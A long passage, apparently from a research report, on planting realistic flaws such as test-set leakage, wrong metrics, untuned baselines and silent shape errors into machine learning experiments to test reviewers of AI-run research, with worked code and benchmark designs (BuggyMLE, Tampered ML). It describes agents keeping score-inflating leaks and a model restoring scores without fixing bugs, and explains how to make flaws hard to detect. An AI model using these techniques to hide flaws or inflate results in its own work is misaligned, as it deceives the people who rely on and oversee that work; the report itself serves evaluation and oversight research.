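Panichella and Liem mainly object that researchers have not settled what the program under test is. They compare machine learning to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and then revise the program until it passes. In this comparison, the training algorithm corresponds to the programmer, the model to the program and the training data to the tests. An operator that mislabels training examples therefore changes the tests, although mutation testing is supposed to change only the program. Edits to the training script are ambiguous, since the script could count as the program or as a specification for it.

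By this reasoning, only edits to finished models clearly qualify as mutation testing. But Panichella and Liem consider some of these edits unrealistic too, because training software follows fixed procedures and would not suddenly duplicate a layer. Edits to finished models also resembled real faults least in the 2025 comparison, even though they fit the classical definition best. This is a reason to set the definition aside when planting bugs and keep the more realistic edits.

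The objection matters more for scoring. Killing probability assumes that the test inputs and their labels are correct and that any mistakes are in the model. A reviewer of an AI-run experiment also has to judge the test data, the scoring code and the choice of comparison, and an error in any of these can occur without affecting the model.

### Errors that kill nothing

The table shows what several errors would do to the predictions of the experiment's main model, and so to its killing probabilities.

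| Error | Main model's predictions on the test set | Killing probability |
|---|---|---|
| Training stops too early | More mistakes | Rises |
| Wrong array shape in the loss | Usually more mistakes | Rises |
| Wrong array shape in the final score | Unchanged | Zero |
| Wrong metric | Unchanged | Zero |
| Baseline run with poor settings | Unchanged | Zero |
| Test examples in the training data | Usually fewer mistakes | Close to zero |

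Leakage is the most awkward case, because an input counts as a kill only if the faulty program's model gets it wrong, and leakage helps the model get test inputs right. A severe leak could therefore look like a harmless edit. Collections of real faults are also biased against leaks. For faults that do not cause a crash, Jahangirova and colleagues required the fixed program to perform at least as well in its worst run as the faulty one did in its best. Removing a leak normally lowers the score, so a leak would fail this check. Programmers are also less likely to ask a forum for help when their accuracy is surprisingly high.

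DeepCrime has no operator that moves test examples into the training data, changes the evaluation metric or weakens a baseline. Its only validation operator removes the validation data altogether. The coupling results therefore provide no evidence about how realistic planted leaks and wrong metrics are.

They are more useful for baselines, because a baseline is usually a trained model too. An organizer could apply DeepCrime's edits to the baseline's training script alone, for example by cutting its epochs or lowering its learning rate, and leave the new method unchanged. The edited baseline might then behave somewhat like one an agent had trained badly. Similar edits to the main model could imitate the shortened training and missing data that Yu and colleagues and Luo and colleagues found in agents' work. But the coupling results concern only the damage to the model. They do not show that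 an agent would choose those settings or that a reviewer would find the unfairness equally hard to notice.

For leakage and metric bugs, an organizer can keep the repeated training but needs to measure something other than kills. For a leak, the natural measure is the gap between the reported score and the score on data not used in the experiment. If a real leak inflates accuracy by 3 to 5 points across five training runs, a planted leak that inflates it by 20 points behaves differently, even if the two look alike in the code. For a wrong metric, the organizer could compare how far the reported result moves and whether the ranking of the methods changes.

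The organizer can also train the clean and planted versions several times each to check whether the bug has an effect that a reviewer could detect by running the code. Among the faults that Jahangirova and colleagues judged realistic, nine from one collection showed no significant difference in performance between the faulty and fixed versions over 20 runs of each. If an experiment's accuracy normally varies by two points between runs, a reviewer who reruns it once has little chance of noticing a bug that lowers accuracy by one point.

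## How leakage, metric, baseline and shape errors are planted

Existing mutation tools have no rules for leaks or wrong metrics, so an organizer has to build most of these flaws by hand. The most convincing ones are lines of code that would be right in a slightly different situation, which gives them an innocent explanation that a crude flaw lacks.

### Test rows in the training data

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of leakage that are visible in code. In overlap leakage, some test rows are also training rows. In preprocessing leakage, the program prepares the training data using a value computed from the training and test data together, such as an average for filling in missing values. In multi-test leakage, someone repeatedly evaluates models on the same test data and can use the scores to choose between them.

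Two lines are enough to plant an overlap:

```
train = rows.sample(frac=0.8)
test = rows.sample(frac=0.2)
```

The second line draws from all the rows instead of the 20% left over, so about 80% of the test rows are also in the training set. If the model memorizes every training row and gets 70% of new rows right, its reported accuracy will be 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 70% = 94%. The correct second line is `test = rows.drop(train.index)`. A programmer could easily make this mistake, since each line looks reasonable alone. A cruder version appends the whole test set to the training set just before training, similar to the leaks Luo and colleagues planted to test their auditor.

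A reviewer can expose both versions by counting the rows that the training and test sets share. Copied rows are a little harder to find. Suppose a programmer balances the classes by making ten copies of every example of a rare disease, then splits the data at random. Almost every copy in the test set will match one in the training set, but the copies may have different row numbers, so the reviewer has to compare their contents.

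Some overlaps involve no shared rows at all. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, examined a published system that recognizes rescue gestures in drone video. Its developers had filmed six people and randomly put 90% of the samples in the training set and 10% in the test set, as this line would do:

```
train, test = train_test_split(frames, test_size=0.1)
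```

The line would be fine if every frame showed a different person, but the same six people appeared in both sets. The system's reported accuracy exceeded 99%, but it may have learned how those six people move and could do much worse with a stranger.

Varga noticed the problem from the published charts. The system hardly ever confused two gestures, and its accuracy was slightly higher on the test data than on the training data. The higher test accuracy is weak evidence, because many programs average training accuracy over an epoch in which the model is still improving. The size of the test set is a better clue. Holding out one person in six would put about 17% of the data in the test set, but the test set had only 10%, which suggests a split by frame. Varga did not retrain the system with a split by person, so the size of the inflation is unknown. Someone planting this flaw can measure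 the inflation by training the model on both splits.

### Selecting features on random labels

The best-known example of preprocessing leakage involves feature selection, which means choosing the input variables (features) that a model will use. It also involves cross-validation, a way to test a model when data are scarce. The researcher divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains on nine of them, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The ten scores are then averaged. This code does the two steps in the wrong order:

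```
X_best = SelectKBest(k=20).fit_transform(X, y)
scores = cross_val_score(LogisticRegression(), X_best, y, cv=10)
```

The first line uses everyone's labels to pick the 20 features that best separate the two classes. Among thousands of features, some will match the labels by chance. The chosen features also match the labels in the test parts, because the selection used those people's labels too. They therefore appear to predict well when the second line tests them.

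Random labels show the effect most clearly, because no method can really do better than 50%. Stanford University's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* present such a simulation alongside a reading from the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman. Hastie (2005) describes another in *Prognostic Models for Cancer Progression using Gene Expression Signatures*, and Yang and colleagues give a third.

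| Simulation | People or samples | Random features | Features selected | Reported error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | 200 | 1,000 | 20 | 3% | 50% |
| Yang and colleagues | 200 | 10,000 | 25 | 24% | 50% |
| Hastie | not given | 20,000 | 200 | can be 0% | 50% |

The 3% in the first row looks too low. Yang and colleagues selected from ten times as many features, which should lower the error further, yet their error was 24%. A rough calculation also gives an error well above 3%. In pure noise, the 20 most significant of 1,000 genes each differ between two groups of 100 people by about 0.38 standard deviations. Together they separate the groups by 0.38 × √20, or 1.7 standard deviations, so a dividing line halfway between the groups would misclassify about 20% of people. An error near zero is much more plausible for the example in lecture slides from the University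 of Michigan, which selects 100 of 5,000 predictors using 50 samples. The same calculation gives a separation of more than seven standard deviations there. An organizer should therefore run the planted version and record its error instead of copying a figure from a textbook example.

The correct procedure repeats the selection inside each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training data. In the Stanford simulation, this brings the error back to about 50%. A reviewer who suspects the flaw can shuffle the labels and rerun everything, including the selection. Accuracy should then drop to chance, but it will stay well above chance if the experiment has a leak.

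People make this mistake for understandable reasons. *A Case Study*, part of an online book, describes a researcher who wanted 80% accuracy and was getting just under 60%. The researcher blamed irrelevant predictors, ranked all of the roughly 10,000 predictors with a simple statistical test, and kept the best 300. A chart of the samples based on those 300 then seemed to confirm that they captured a real difference. Hastie reported seeing the same error in several high-profile papers within a couple of years. An organizer could imitate this history by leaving a disappointing first result in the log, followed by a note about removing uninformative features. Selecting features using the test labels alone would be less realistic, because nobody would do that by accident.

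### Preprocessing that ignores the labels

Many preprocessing steps use the test data but not the labels. The programmer might rescale every feature to the same range or fill gaps with a median, for example. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, found this in code written by their AI agent for machine learning competitions. The agent had joined the training and test tables and filled missing ages and spending amounts with medians of the combined table. The code looked roughly like this:

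```
both = pd.concat([train, test])
both["Age"] = both["Age"].fillna(both["Age"].median())
```

In a code comment, the agent justified computing the median on the combined training and test sets as "Consistent Preprocessing", which sounds like good practice. The comment makes this an excellent model for how a planted leak should look, but the flaw may be nearly harmless. If the two sets are large random samples of the same data, combining them hardly changes the median.

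Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showed that preprocessing all the data before cross-validation can bias a result substantially, in either direction, even when the preprocessing doesn't use the labels. The size and sign of the bias depend on the data, the preprocessing, the model and the sizes of the training and validation sets. They also found the practice in 7 of 20 papers in the journal *Science* that used cross-validation. Respected sources have encouraged this practice. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* describes choosing the most variable features before cross-validation as safe because this "does not give the predictors an unfair advantage". The user guide for LIBSVM, a popular machine learning package, recommends rescaling all the data first.

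To test whether reviewers can prevent a wrong conclusion, an organizer should plant this kind of leak in a small dataset with many features, where the effect is likely to be larger, and rerun the code to confirm that the conclusion changes.

Nam and colleagues also describe a leak with a large effect, in which the agent built new features from the answer it was supposed to predict. That answer would not be available for new cases. Accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.8% on the validation data but fell from 80.3% to 73.4% on the test data, so a reviewer could see the problem by comparing the two scores. To hide it, someone planting this bug would need a dataset whose test file also contains the answer, so that both scores rise.

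### Choosing by the test score

Multi-test leakage can also take two lines:

```
scores = {s: test_accuracy(train(s)) for s in settings}
print(max(scores.values()))
```

The program trains a model with each setting and reports the highest test score. Some models score higher by luck, and taking the maximum favours them. *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (2018) includes simulations with 40 samples, 1,000 random features and a true error of 50%. The selected model's validation error averaged between 42.5% and 46.2%, depending on the type of classifier. Real data show the same effect. In *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (2009), Tibshirani and Tibshirani used cross-validation to choose how many genes a cancer classifier should use. The lowest cross-validation error was 4.7%, with 23 genes, but that classifier's error on separate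 test data was 8%.

In a realistic version of this error, the agent would choose settings using data labeled "validation", which is proper, and then report the same score as the final result. In a crude version, it would try 500 random starting points and keep the best test score, only to raise the reported result. The check for either is to evaluate the chosen model once on data that played no part in the choice.

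Tuning on the test set may leave no sign in the script. An agent could edit one setting by hand, rerun the script, look at the test score, and do this 20 times. The final script would correctly evaluate a single model once, and only the logs would show the other 19 attempts. An organizer who plants this version has to write or generate logs of those attempts, or the reviewer would have nothing to find.

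### What leakage detectors find

Yang and colleagues built a program that looks for all three kinds of leakage without running the code. It tracks each dataset from line to line and separates operations that handle each row alone, such as replacing a gap with a fixed value, from those that combine rows, such as computing an average. It warns if the training data depend on a combination that included test rows, if a model trains on data related to its test set, or if the code never evaluates any model on data used only once.

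They checked the detector against a manual inspection of 100 public notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results. It ran on 94 of them and raised 41 alarms, 40 of them correct. It missed 19 of the 59 leaks, some because it did not support the software libraries involved. The first manual inspection was also wrong about seven notebooks, so even a person looking only for leakage makes mistakes. When run on more than 100,000 public notebooks, the detector raised alarms for nearly 30% of them. An organizer should therefore run such a detector on the original experiment before planting anything.

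What the detector misses matters when choosing leaks to plant. By default it treats two pieces of the same dataset as a proper split, so it would not flag a training set of rows 1–100 and a test set that starts at row 51. Yang and colleagues considered such overlaps very rare. The detector also misses features that give away the answer and frames that show the same person, because finding them requires knowing what the data mean. It also can't detect whether test data was used in earlier versions of the notebook. If reviewers have such a tool and it can flag every planted leak, the test will mostly measure whether they ran it.

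*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the same detector into a code editor and adds automatic repairs. For overlap leakage, the repair replaces the wrong dataset with the training set. For preprocessing leakage, it moves the split above the preprocessing. For multi-test leakage, it inserts a placeholder command that loads new test data, which the user has to supply because no edit to the code can make a used test set unseen again.

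Nam and colleagues had a language model read the preprocessing code and rewrite it if it contained a leak. This can catch features built from the target, which Yang and colleagues' program cannot. But the language model is given only the preprocessing code, so it would miss an agent that chooses its final model by test score.

### Averaging the averages

Programs usually evaluate a model on one batch of examples at a time. A common way to combine the results is to average the batches' accuracies:

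```
accs = [accuracy(model, batch) for batch in batches]
print(sum(accs) / len(accs))
```

This is correct if all batches have the same size, but the last batch is often smaller because it holds the leftover examples. Suppose a test set of 210 examples forms three batches.

| Batch | Examples | Correct | Accuracy | Weight in the program | Proper weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 90% | 33.3% | 47.6% |
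| 2 | 100 | 90 | 90% | 33.3% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| Result | 210 | 185 | | 76.7% | 88.1% |

The program reports 76.7%, although the model got 185 of 210 examples right, or 88.1%. If the model had got all ten examples in the last batch right, the program would have reported 93.3% instead of 90.5%. With randomly ordered data, the flaw is equally likely to raise or lower the score, but if the file is sorted so that unusually hard examples come last, it will lower the score every time.

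The flaw makes little difference on a large test set. With 100 full batches at 90% and a final batch of ten at 50%, the program reports 89.6% when the true accuracy is just under 90.0%. If an organizer pastes these two lines into an experiment with 50,000 test images, the flaw is too small to be worth finding. A comparison between two methods may be affected even less than either score, because both are evaluated on the same final batch.

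Averaging over batches can give the wrong value for other metrics even when the batches are the same size. Recall, for example, is the share of true cases that a model finds. Suppose one batch of 100 contains a single case, which the model finds, and another contains nine, of which it finds three. The average of the two recalls is 67%, but the model found four of the ten cases, so its recall is 40%. This version of the bug makes the model look much better than it is, and the code looks just as ordinary.

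A reviewer can expose all of these errors by counting the right and wrong answers in the saved predictions and recomputing the metric from the totals. The same check would catch a cruder bug, such as a line that adds five points to the score or replaces it with a constant, but anyone reading the code would find that first.

Documented metric errors more often involve choosing the wrong metric than averaging it badly. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi et al., 2026) examined 101 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. Most parts contain none, so accuracy is misleading, as it is in fraud detection. Of the 97 papers that sorted code into buggy and bug-free parts, 38 reported accuracy, and only 58 used a metric that shows whether a model does better than guessing. An earlier review that the audit cites found at least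 one result worse than random guessing in 16 of 33 studies.

An organizer could plant a metric error by replacing a suitable metric with accuracy throughout the code and report. A reviewer can check for this by computing the accuracy of a model that always predicts the most common class. If that model gets 92% and the new method gets 93%, the new method's result is much less impressive than it looked. Destefanis and colleagues did not count reporting accuracy as an error when a paper warned that the figure could mislead, so the organizer has to leave such warnings out.

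### One try against twenty

An unfair baseline can come from two individually reasonable lines:

```
old = val_accuracy(train(old_method))
new = max(val_accuracy(train(new_method, s)) for s in settings)
```

The first line runs the baseline once with its default settings. The second tries every setting for the new method and keeps the best score. Suppose the methods are equally good, no setting is better than another, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Scores vary about that much on a random sample of 3,600 test examples when the true accuracy is 90%. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the new method would appear 1.87 × 0.5, or about 0.9 points better.

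| Settings tried for the new method | Average apparent gain | Chance that the new method scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 5 | 0.6 points | 83% |
| 20 | 0.9 points | 95% |
| 100 | 1.3 points | 99% |

The last column follows from counting. With 21 equally good runs, the baseline's single run is best one time in 21, so the new method wins the other 20. These figures assume the runs vary independently. If half of the variance comes from something all the runs share, such as the test examples, trying 20 settings adds about 0.7 points instead of 0.9.

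In practice, settings also differ in true accuracy. Suppose these true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 20 settings will then appear about 2.1 points better than a typical one. About 0.4 points of this is luck, which rerunning the chosen models on fresh data would remove. The other 1.7 points are a real benefit of tuning, which the baseline might also have gained. To remove that part of the unfair advantage, the reviewer has to give the baseline the same 20 tries.

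A realistic way to plant an unfair baseline is to leave it on the library's default settings, perhaps after a tuning run that timed out. Crippling it, for example with a learning rate so high that it never learns, is too crude because a reviewer would notice an established method doing no better than chance. Giving the baseline different inputs from the proposed method can be just as unfair, as in the energy forecasting case that Fei and colleagues documented.

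Published papers often omit the information needed to judge a small gain. Destefanis and colleagues found that only 32 of the 83 papers for which it was relevant reported how much their results varied. Without any measure of variation, a reviewer can't tell whether a gain of 0.9 points could easily be luck. For a planted baseline flaw, the organizer should either include repeated runs in the files or give the reviewer enough computing time to do them.

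### A table where there should be a column

The silent shape error that compares every prediction with every label takes a single line of training code:

```
loss = ((pred - y) ** 2).mean()
```

The line is correct if `pred` and `y` are both lists of n numbers, but many neural networks return predictions of shape (n, 1), which makes the result an n-by-n table. Suppose the labels are 1 and 2, and the model predicts them perfectly.

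| Squared difference | Label 1 | Label 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction 2 | 1 | 0 |

The mean squared error should be 0, but the program computes (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. If the model instead predicts 1.5 both times, every entry in the table is 0.25, so the mean is also 0.25. The faulty loss is therefore lower for a model that has learned nothing than for a perfect one.

This holds for any set of labels. If p stands for the predictions, y for the labels and ȳ for the labels' mean, then

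average of (p − y)² over all pairs = average of (p − ȳ)² + variance of y.

Training cannot change the variance of the labels, so it can only reduce the first term, which is zero when every prediction equals ȳ. The loss falls at first, as it does in a normal run, and then levels off at the variance of the labels. A reviewer can find the bug by looking for almost identical predictions or by training the model on five examples. A working model should fit five examples almost perfectly, but this one's loss will never fall below the variance of the five labels. A one-line check that `pred` and `y` have the same shape would have prevented the problem.

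The code's history can make this bug look natural. An agent might start with a model that returns a plain list and later replace it with one that returns a column, without changing the line that computes the loss. Writing the formula by hand also matters, because PyTorch's built-in mean squared error function prints a warning when the shapes don't match. A crudely planted version would reshape the labels just before the subtraction for no apparent reason.

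In the final score, the same mistake can make a worse model score better than a perfect one. With labels 1 and 2, a perfect model gets a mean squared error of 0.5, while a model that always predicts 1.5 gets 0.25. This can also happen with accuracy. If 95% of cases belong to one class and the program compares every prediction with every label, a perfect model scores 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, while a model that always predicts the common class scores 95%.

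Most shape errors cause a visible failure. In their running example, Yang and colleagues wrote the results of a train-test split in the wrong order, with the training labels second, where the library returns the test inputs. Truong and colleagues made the same mistake in one of their repaired examples. In a working script, the next line would usually crash because it would try to match the training inputs with test inputs of a different size. A planted shape error has to use shapes that are wrong but compatible, so the code still runs, like the error that Fei and colleagues found in an agent's scoring of weather forecasts.

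### Flaws with no line to point at

The faulty loss, the overlapping samples and the averaged batches are flaws of commission, meaning that a line does something wrong and correcting it removes the flaw. An untuned baseline is a flaw of omission, because 19 tuning runs were never done. The random split of video frames is between the two. A line of code performs the split, but that line is wrong only because of a fact about the data that appears nowhere in the code.

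Planting an omission takes more work than planting the faulty loss, which only requires changing one line and rerunning the experiment. To turn a well-tuned baseline into an untuned one, an organizer has to remove the tuning code, its logs and its results, rewrite the part of the report that described the tuning, and recompute every table that used the old score. If one of these steps goes wrong, the reviewer may find a mismatch between files instead of the intended flaw.

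The organizer also has to decide when an omission becomes an error. If the new method gets 20 tries and the baseline gets 15, the extra tries add less than 0.1 points through luck under the earlier assumptions, and few people would object. If the baseline gets one try, the comparison is clearly unfair, but there is no natural boundary in between. Whether the omission is an error also depends on what the agent claims. "Better than the old method with default settings" is a true but limited statement, and it becomes misleading if the agent leaves out "with default settings".

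Even experts can have trouble establishing whether something is missing. In an audit by Destefanis and colleagues, two team members read each of the 101 papers. They concluded that 24 papers did not test their models on separate data, but they could not tell for another seven. An organizer at least knows what was done in the planted experiment. A file name and line number are enough only for flaws of commission. For an omission, the record should also state what the agent did, what it should have done, which claim this undermines and how much the result changes when someone does it properly.

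Scoring is harder too, because a reviewer can raise a general objection that fits almost any experiment, such as "the baseline may not have been tuned properly", without having found anything. The organizer could prepare two copies of the experiment, one in which the baseline had 20 tries and one in which it had a single try, and show them to different reviewers. If 70% of reviewers complain about tuning when the baseline is untuned and 60% complain when it is fine, counting complaints alone would give a detection rate of 70%, although most reviewers apparently complained out of habit. The organizer could also require reviewers to cite evidence, such as the number of runs for each method in the logs.

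Sometimes a reviewer can test for an undisclosed choice without finding a record of it. Hastie describes a prominent 2004 study that linked two groups of genes to survival in patients with a type of lymphoma. The researchers developed their model on half of the patients and confirmed it on the other half. The finding disappeared when Robert Tibshirani repeated the analysis with the halves swapped, and also when he slightly changed the permitted size of the gene groups. The original researchers replied in a published rebuttal that they had followed standard procedures and found a significant result on the test set. The reanalysis shows that the result was fragile, but a result can be fragile without leakage or a hidden search. Organizers who plant a hidden search should therefore decide in advance whether a reviewer who reports only fragility gets credit for finding it.

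### Which flaws flatter the result

How a flaw affects the headline result, usually the new method's advantage over a baseline, depends on where the flaw is.

| Planted flaw | Usual effect on the new method's apparent advantage |
|---|---|
| Test rows in the training data of both methods | Raises both scores, and raises the advantage if the new method memorizes more |
| Features selected with everyone's labels, for the new method only | Raises it |
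| Gaps filled or features rescaled using all the data | Either direction, often negligible |
| New method's settings chosen by test score | Raises it |
| Accuracy averaged over unequal batches | Either direction |
| Untuned baseline | Raises it |
| Faulty loss in the new method's training | Lowers it sharply |
| Faulty loss in the baseline's training | Raises it sharply |

The last two rows contain the same wrong line, so an organizer can change a flaw's direction without changing its form and compare how often reviewers find each version.

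Honest errors that make the result look better are more likely to survive until the review. When a new method does badly, its developer looks for a bug, but a good result gives them less reason to look. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors that raise the result and 100 that lower it, and it finds 20 of those that raise it and 60 of those that lower it. The reviewer then receives 80 errors that raise the result and 40 that lower it, so two thirds of the remaining errors make the result look better. A disappointing result can also lead to new errors. In *A Case Study*, the researcher's first analysis was sound but inaccurate, and the search for improvements ended with a leak.

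Agents can filter errors in this way without any preference for good news. Nam and colleagues' agent repeatedly rewrites parts of its code and keeps a new version only if the validation score improves. It will usually discard a change with a harmful bug, but it may keep one with a leak because the leak raises the score. The features built from the answer raised the validation score by almost five points, so a rule based only on this score would accept them.

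Most flaws planted in work by agents of this kind should therefore raise the score that the agent was trying to improve, but some should lower it. The weather forecasting error made every forecast look worse and still went uncorrected. Luo and colleagues also found no sign that agents chose metrics to make their results look better. Errors that lower the score can be harmful too. A faulty loss in a new method's training could lead an agent to report that a good idea does not work, and a reviewer may see little reason to question a negative result.

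## Asking a language model to insert a flaw

Planting one convincing flaw by hand can mean rewriting code, logs and tables, so researchers who need hundreds of flaws have a language model plant them. The model can read a project, choose a flaw that suits the project and write the edit. The researchers still have to show that the edit does harm. Wu and colleagues ran the code with and without each bug. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, edited written plans for experiments and, without running the experiments, asked people whether the edited plan was worse.

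### Injector, oracle, solver and evaluator

Wu and colleagues' system, BuggyMLE, starts from 222 working machine learning projects. Its benchmark consists of 22 of them, written for past competitions on the data science site Kaggle. The team chose projects that run quickly, give a stable score and respond to code changes.

The *injector* is a language model agent that explores a project and plants bugs wherever they fit, from data loading to evaluation. It has no list of bug types to follow. The researchers control the difficulty by setting how many files, lines and separate blocks of code the agent must change. Scripts then run the edited project, which must either crash or score more than three standard deviations worse than the clean project's average. If the clean project averages 90% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the edited one must score below 88.8%. If nobody has measured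 the standard deviation, the score must be at least 10% worse. A run that finishes must also produce a valid score. If the edits fail any of these checks, the agent gets a diagnosis and up to five more attempts.

Passing the checks shows only that the edits lower the score together, so a second agent, the *oracle*, identifies which ones are responsible. It first undoes the edits one after another, starting with those it ranks as most important, until the score returns to normal. It then applies each edit alone to the clean project. Suppose edits A, B and C together lower a score from 90% to 70%. Undoing A raises it to 79%, and undoing B as well brings it back to 90%. Applied alone to the clean project, A lowers the score to 80%, B lowers it to 79% and C leaves it at 90%. The oracle then records A and B as bugs and C as a decoy.

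Testing each edit alone can miss bugs that do harm only in combination. For example, sorting the data by class is harmless if the program shuffles the rows before splitting them, and removing the shuffle is harmless if the rows are already in random order. If both edits are made, the test set could contain whole classes that the model never saw in training, but the oracle would label each edit a decoy.

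The *solver* is the AI model under test. It has to repair the project without access to the clean code or a list of bugs, but it is given the clean project's score. The *evaluator* then reruns the repaired project and requires it to reach at least 99% of that score. It also checks that the program still uses the files that contained the bugs, and a language model compares each repair with the record of the injector's changes.

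In projects with ten bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 restored the score in 64% of cases but fixed every bug in only 14%. It had often compensated for the remaining bugs by improving other parts of the project's model. So although a drop in the score can prove that a planted bug matters, a recovered score doesn't mean anyone found it. The best model's rate of complete repairs fell from 95% with one bug per project to 9% in the hardest group, which had 23 to 60 bugs each.

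The record of planted bugs is unusually reliable. Undoing all the recorded bugs reproduced the clean score to within 0.007% in each of the 22 projects. In the hardest group, 1,042 of the 1,068 bugs individually lowered the test score or caused a failure.

### From sabotage to honest mistakes

Claude Opus 5 rated the realism of the 364 edits in the original pool at an average of 3.4 out of 5. Of the 222 bugs in the benchmark's three easier groups, nearly half scored 4 or 5 and about 7% scored 1.

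| Rating | What the bugs have in common | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An invented fact about the data or a software library serves as the excuse | Hard-coding a made-up property of the dataset |
| 2–3 | A real technique appears in the wrong place | Shuffling the inputs but not their labels; rounding probabilities when the metric depends on their order |
| 4–5 | A competent engineer could write the code by accident | Returning sorted positions instead of ranks; using an activation function that hampers training |

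The sorted positions are a good example of a bug that is both realistic and certainly wrong. Suppose a model gives three recordings the scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, and the program should convert these to ranks, with 0 for the lowest:

```
scores.argsort()            # 2, 0, 1
scores.argsort().argsort()  # 1, 2, 0
```

The first line lists the positions of the lowest, middle and highest scores. The second gives each recording's rank, which is what the program needs. If the program uses the first line instead, the highest-scoring recording gets the lowest rank. Both lines return the numbers 0 to 2 in some order, so the output looks normal.

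A machine learning practitioner also rated 30 randomly chosen bugs before seeing the model's ratings, and considered 27 of them plausible in a real project. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 74% to 97%, and the practitioner's ratings are only one person's opinion. Plausibility is also a fairly low bar, since about 28 of the 30 would have passed if the practitioner had rejected only bugs that the model rated 1. The practitioner's rating fell in the same band as the model's for 27 of the 30 bugs, which gives some support to the finer distinctions too.

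The team examined ten models' repairs bug by bug, and each model fixed a smaller share of the bugs rated 4 or 5 than of any other group. One reason may be that realistic bugs are harder to notice. Another may be that nobody could identify many of them as errors just by reading the code. Wu and colleagues describe the realistic bugs as typically plausible but suboptimal modelling choices, such as discarding too many negative examples, that happen to hurt performance on a particular dataset.

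In one project, which identifies who wrote short passages, the ten planted bugs include limiting the vocabulary to the 3,000 most frequent words and raising a smoothing constant from 0.2 to 5.0. A reviewer who saw the vocabulary limit in an agent's experiment might reasonably leave it alone. The solver, however, had the clean project's score for comparison. A small model the team had trained on such repairs fixed seven of the ten bugs at once, then used the remaining gap to that score as a sign that more were left, and found the other three. Reviewers of a new experiment have no such score, so they may do much worse on this kind of bug.

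### A filter that throws away leaks

BuggyMLE's rule works well for bugs that make a model worse, but leakage usually makes a reported score better. Kaggle keeps the test labels secret, so a project cannot train on them, but it can train on the validation rows it uses to check its progress. The validation score then rises while the test score may stay the same, and the team defines an edit that changes at most the validation score as a decoy.

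Of the 364 edits in the original pool, 94 were decoys of this kind. The team removed all but four of them from the three easier groups. The paper does not report whether validation scores rose or fell, so some of the 94 may have inflated the score, others may have lowered it, and some may have had no effect. The injector apparently planted leaks, because the paper lists keeping a true holdout set and fitting scalers only on the training data among the good practices the bugs violate.

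Some leaks can pass the filter. For example, a program may stop training when the validation score stops improving. If the validation rows are also in the training data, that score may keep rising long after the model has begun to memorize, and the program will train for too long. The test score then falls, and the oracle records a bug. The filter is therefore more likely to pass leaks that damage the model than leaks that only make it look better, although both would mislead a researcher who reports the validation score.

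If a program computes its own final score, letting test rows into its training data raises that score. The oracle gives edits that improve the score a separate label and does not count them as verified bugs, even though Luo and colleagues looked for unusually high test scores when they tested agents for leakage.

An organizer who wants to keep leaks can add a second rule based on the gap between the reported score and the score on untouched data. The numbers in this table are invented, and the experiment reports its validation score:

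| Edit | Validation score | Test score | Does the test score get worse? | Does the gap change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 81% | | |
| Learning rate far too low | 74% | 73% | Yes | No |
| Labels off by one in the test predictions | 82% | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Validation rows in the training data | 95% | 81% | No | Yes |
| Variable renamed | 82% | 81% | No | No |

The organizer should keep an edit if it satisfies either rule, because the first misses the leak and the second misses the bad learning rate. If the experiment reports its test score, measuring the gap requires additional data that the experiment never used.

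The two rules together would still miss an untuned baseline or a badly chosen metric, so the organizer has to check for these by comparing the experiment's conclusion with and without the flaw. A statistically clear drop can also be too small to matter. For example, if a project gives the same score every time, its standard deviation is zero, so any drop exceeds three standard deviations.

Wu and colleagues excluded 16 of their 200 training projects because an automated audit flagged every repair attempt for suspected leakage, based on unusually high scores. This was a sensible precaution for training a model, but some of those projects may have contained real, unplanned leaks, which would be useful to anyone trying to plant realistic ones.

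### Changing 2% of a research plan

Ebadian and colleagues worked with research plans, so they could plant flaws that no test score would reveal. They took experiments from 981 papers selected for talks or special recognition at three leading machine learning conferences. For each experiment, a language model listed the facts, such as the data, procedure, metric and controls, and marked as unspecified anything the paper left out. It then turned the list into a plan of about 1,000 words.

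To plant a flaw, the model first worked out what to change in the experiment and why this would undermine it, then edited the plan. Separating the two steps helps keep the change methodological, since a model that starts by rewriting prose may mostly change the style. The median edit altered 2.0% of the text, or about 20 words, and no edit altered as much as 10%.

In the practice example for the human reviewers, the flawed plan tunes its settings on the test set. It also contains a phrase about following established best practices, which sounds rigorous but doesn't affect the experiment.

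Each pair of plans had to pass a series of automated checks, which the researchers call gates. If a pair failed, the model could repair it or try again once before the researchers discarded it.

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithful original | The fact list matches the paper, and the original plan matches the fact list |
| Complete original | The original plan is consistent and understandable by itself |
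| Real departure | The edited detail does not match another version of the experiment in the paper |
| Different experiment | No single implementation could satisfy both plans |
| Visible flaw | A reader can detect the flaw without consulting the paper |
| No telltale cues | Neither odd prose nor comments about the editing reveal which plan is flawed |

Claude models ran all these checks. Claude Opus 4.6, which also planted the flaws, ran most of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for telltale cues. The checks establish that the plans differ and that a reader could notice the intended flaw. They are much weaker evidence that the flaw makes the experiment worse, because a model that misjudges a flaw's importance when planting it may misjudge it again when checking.

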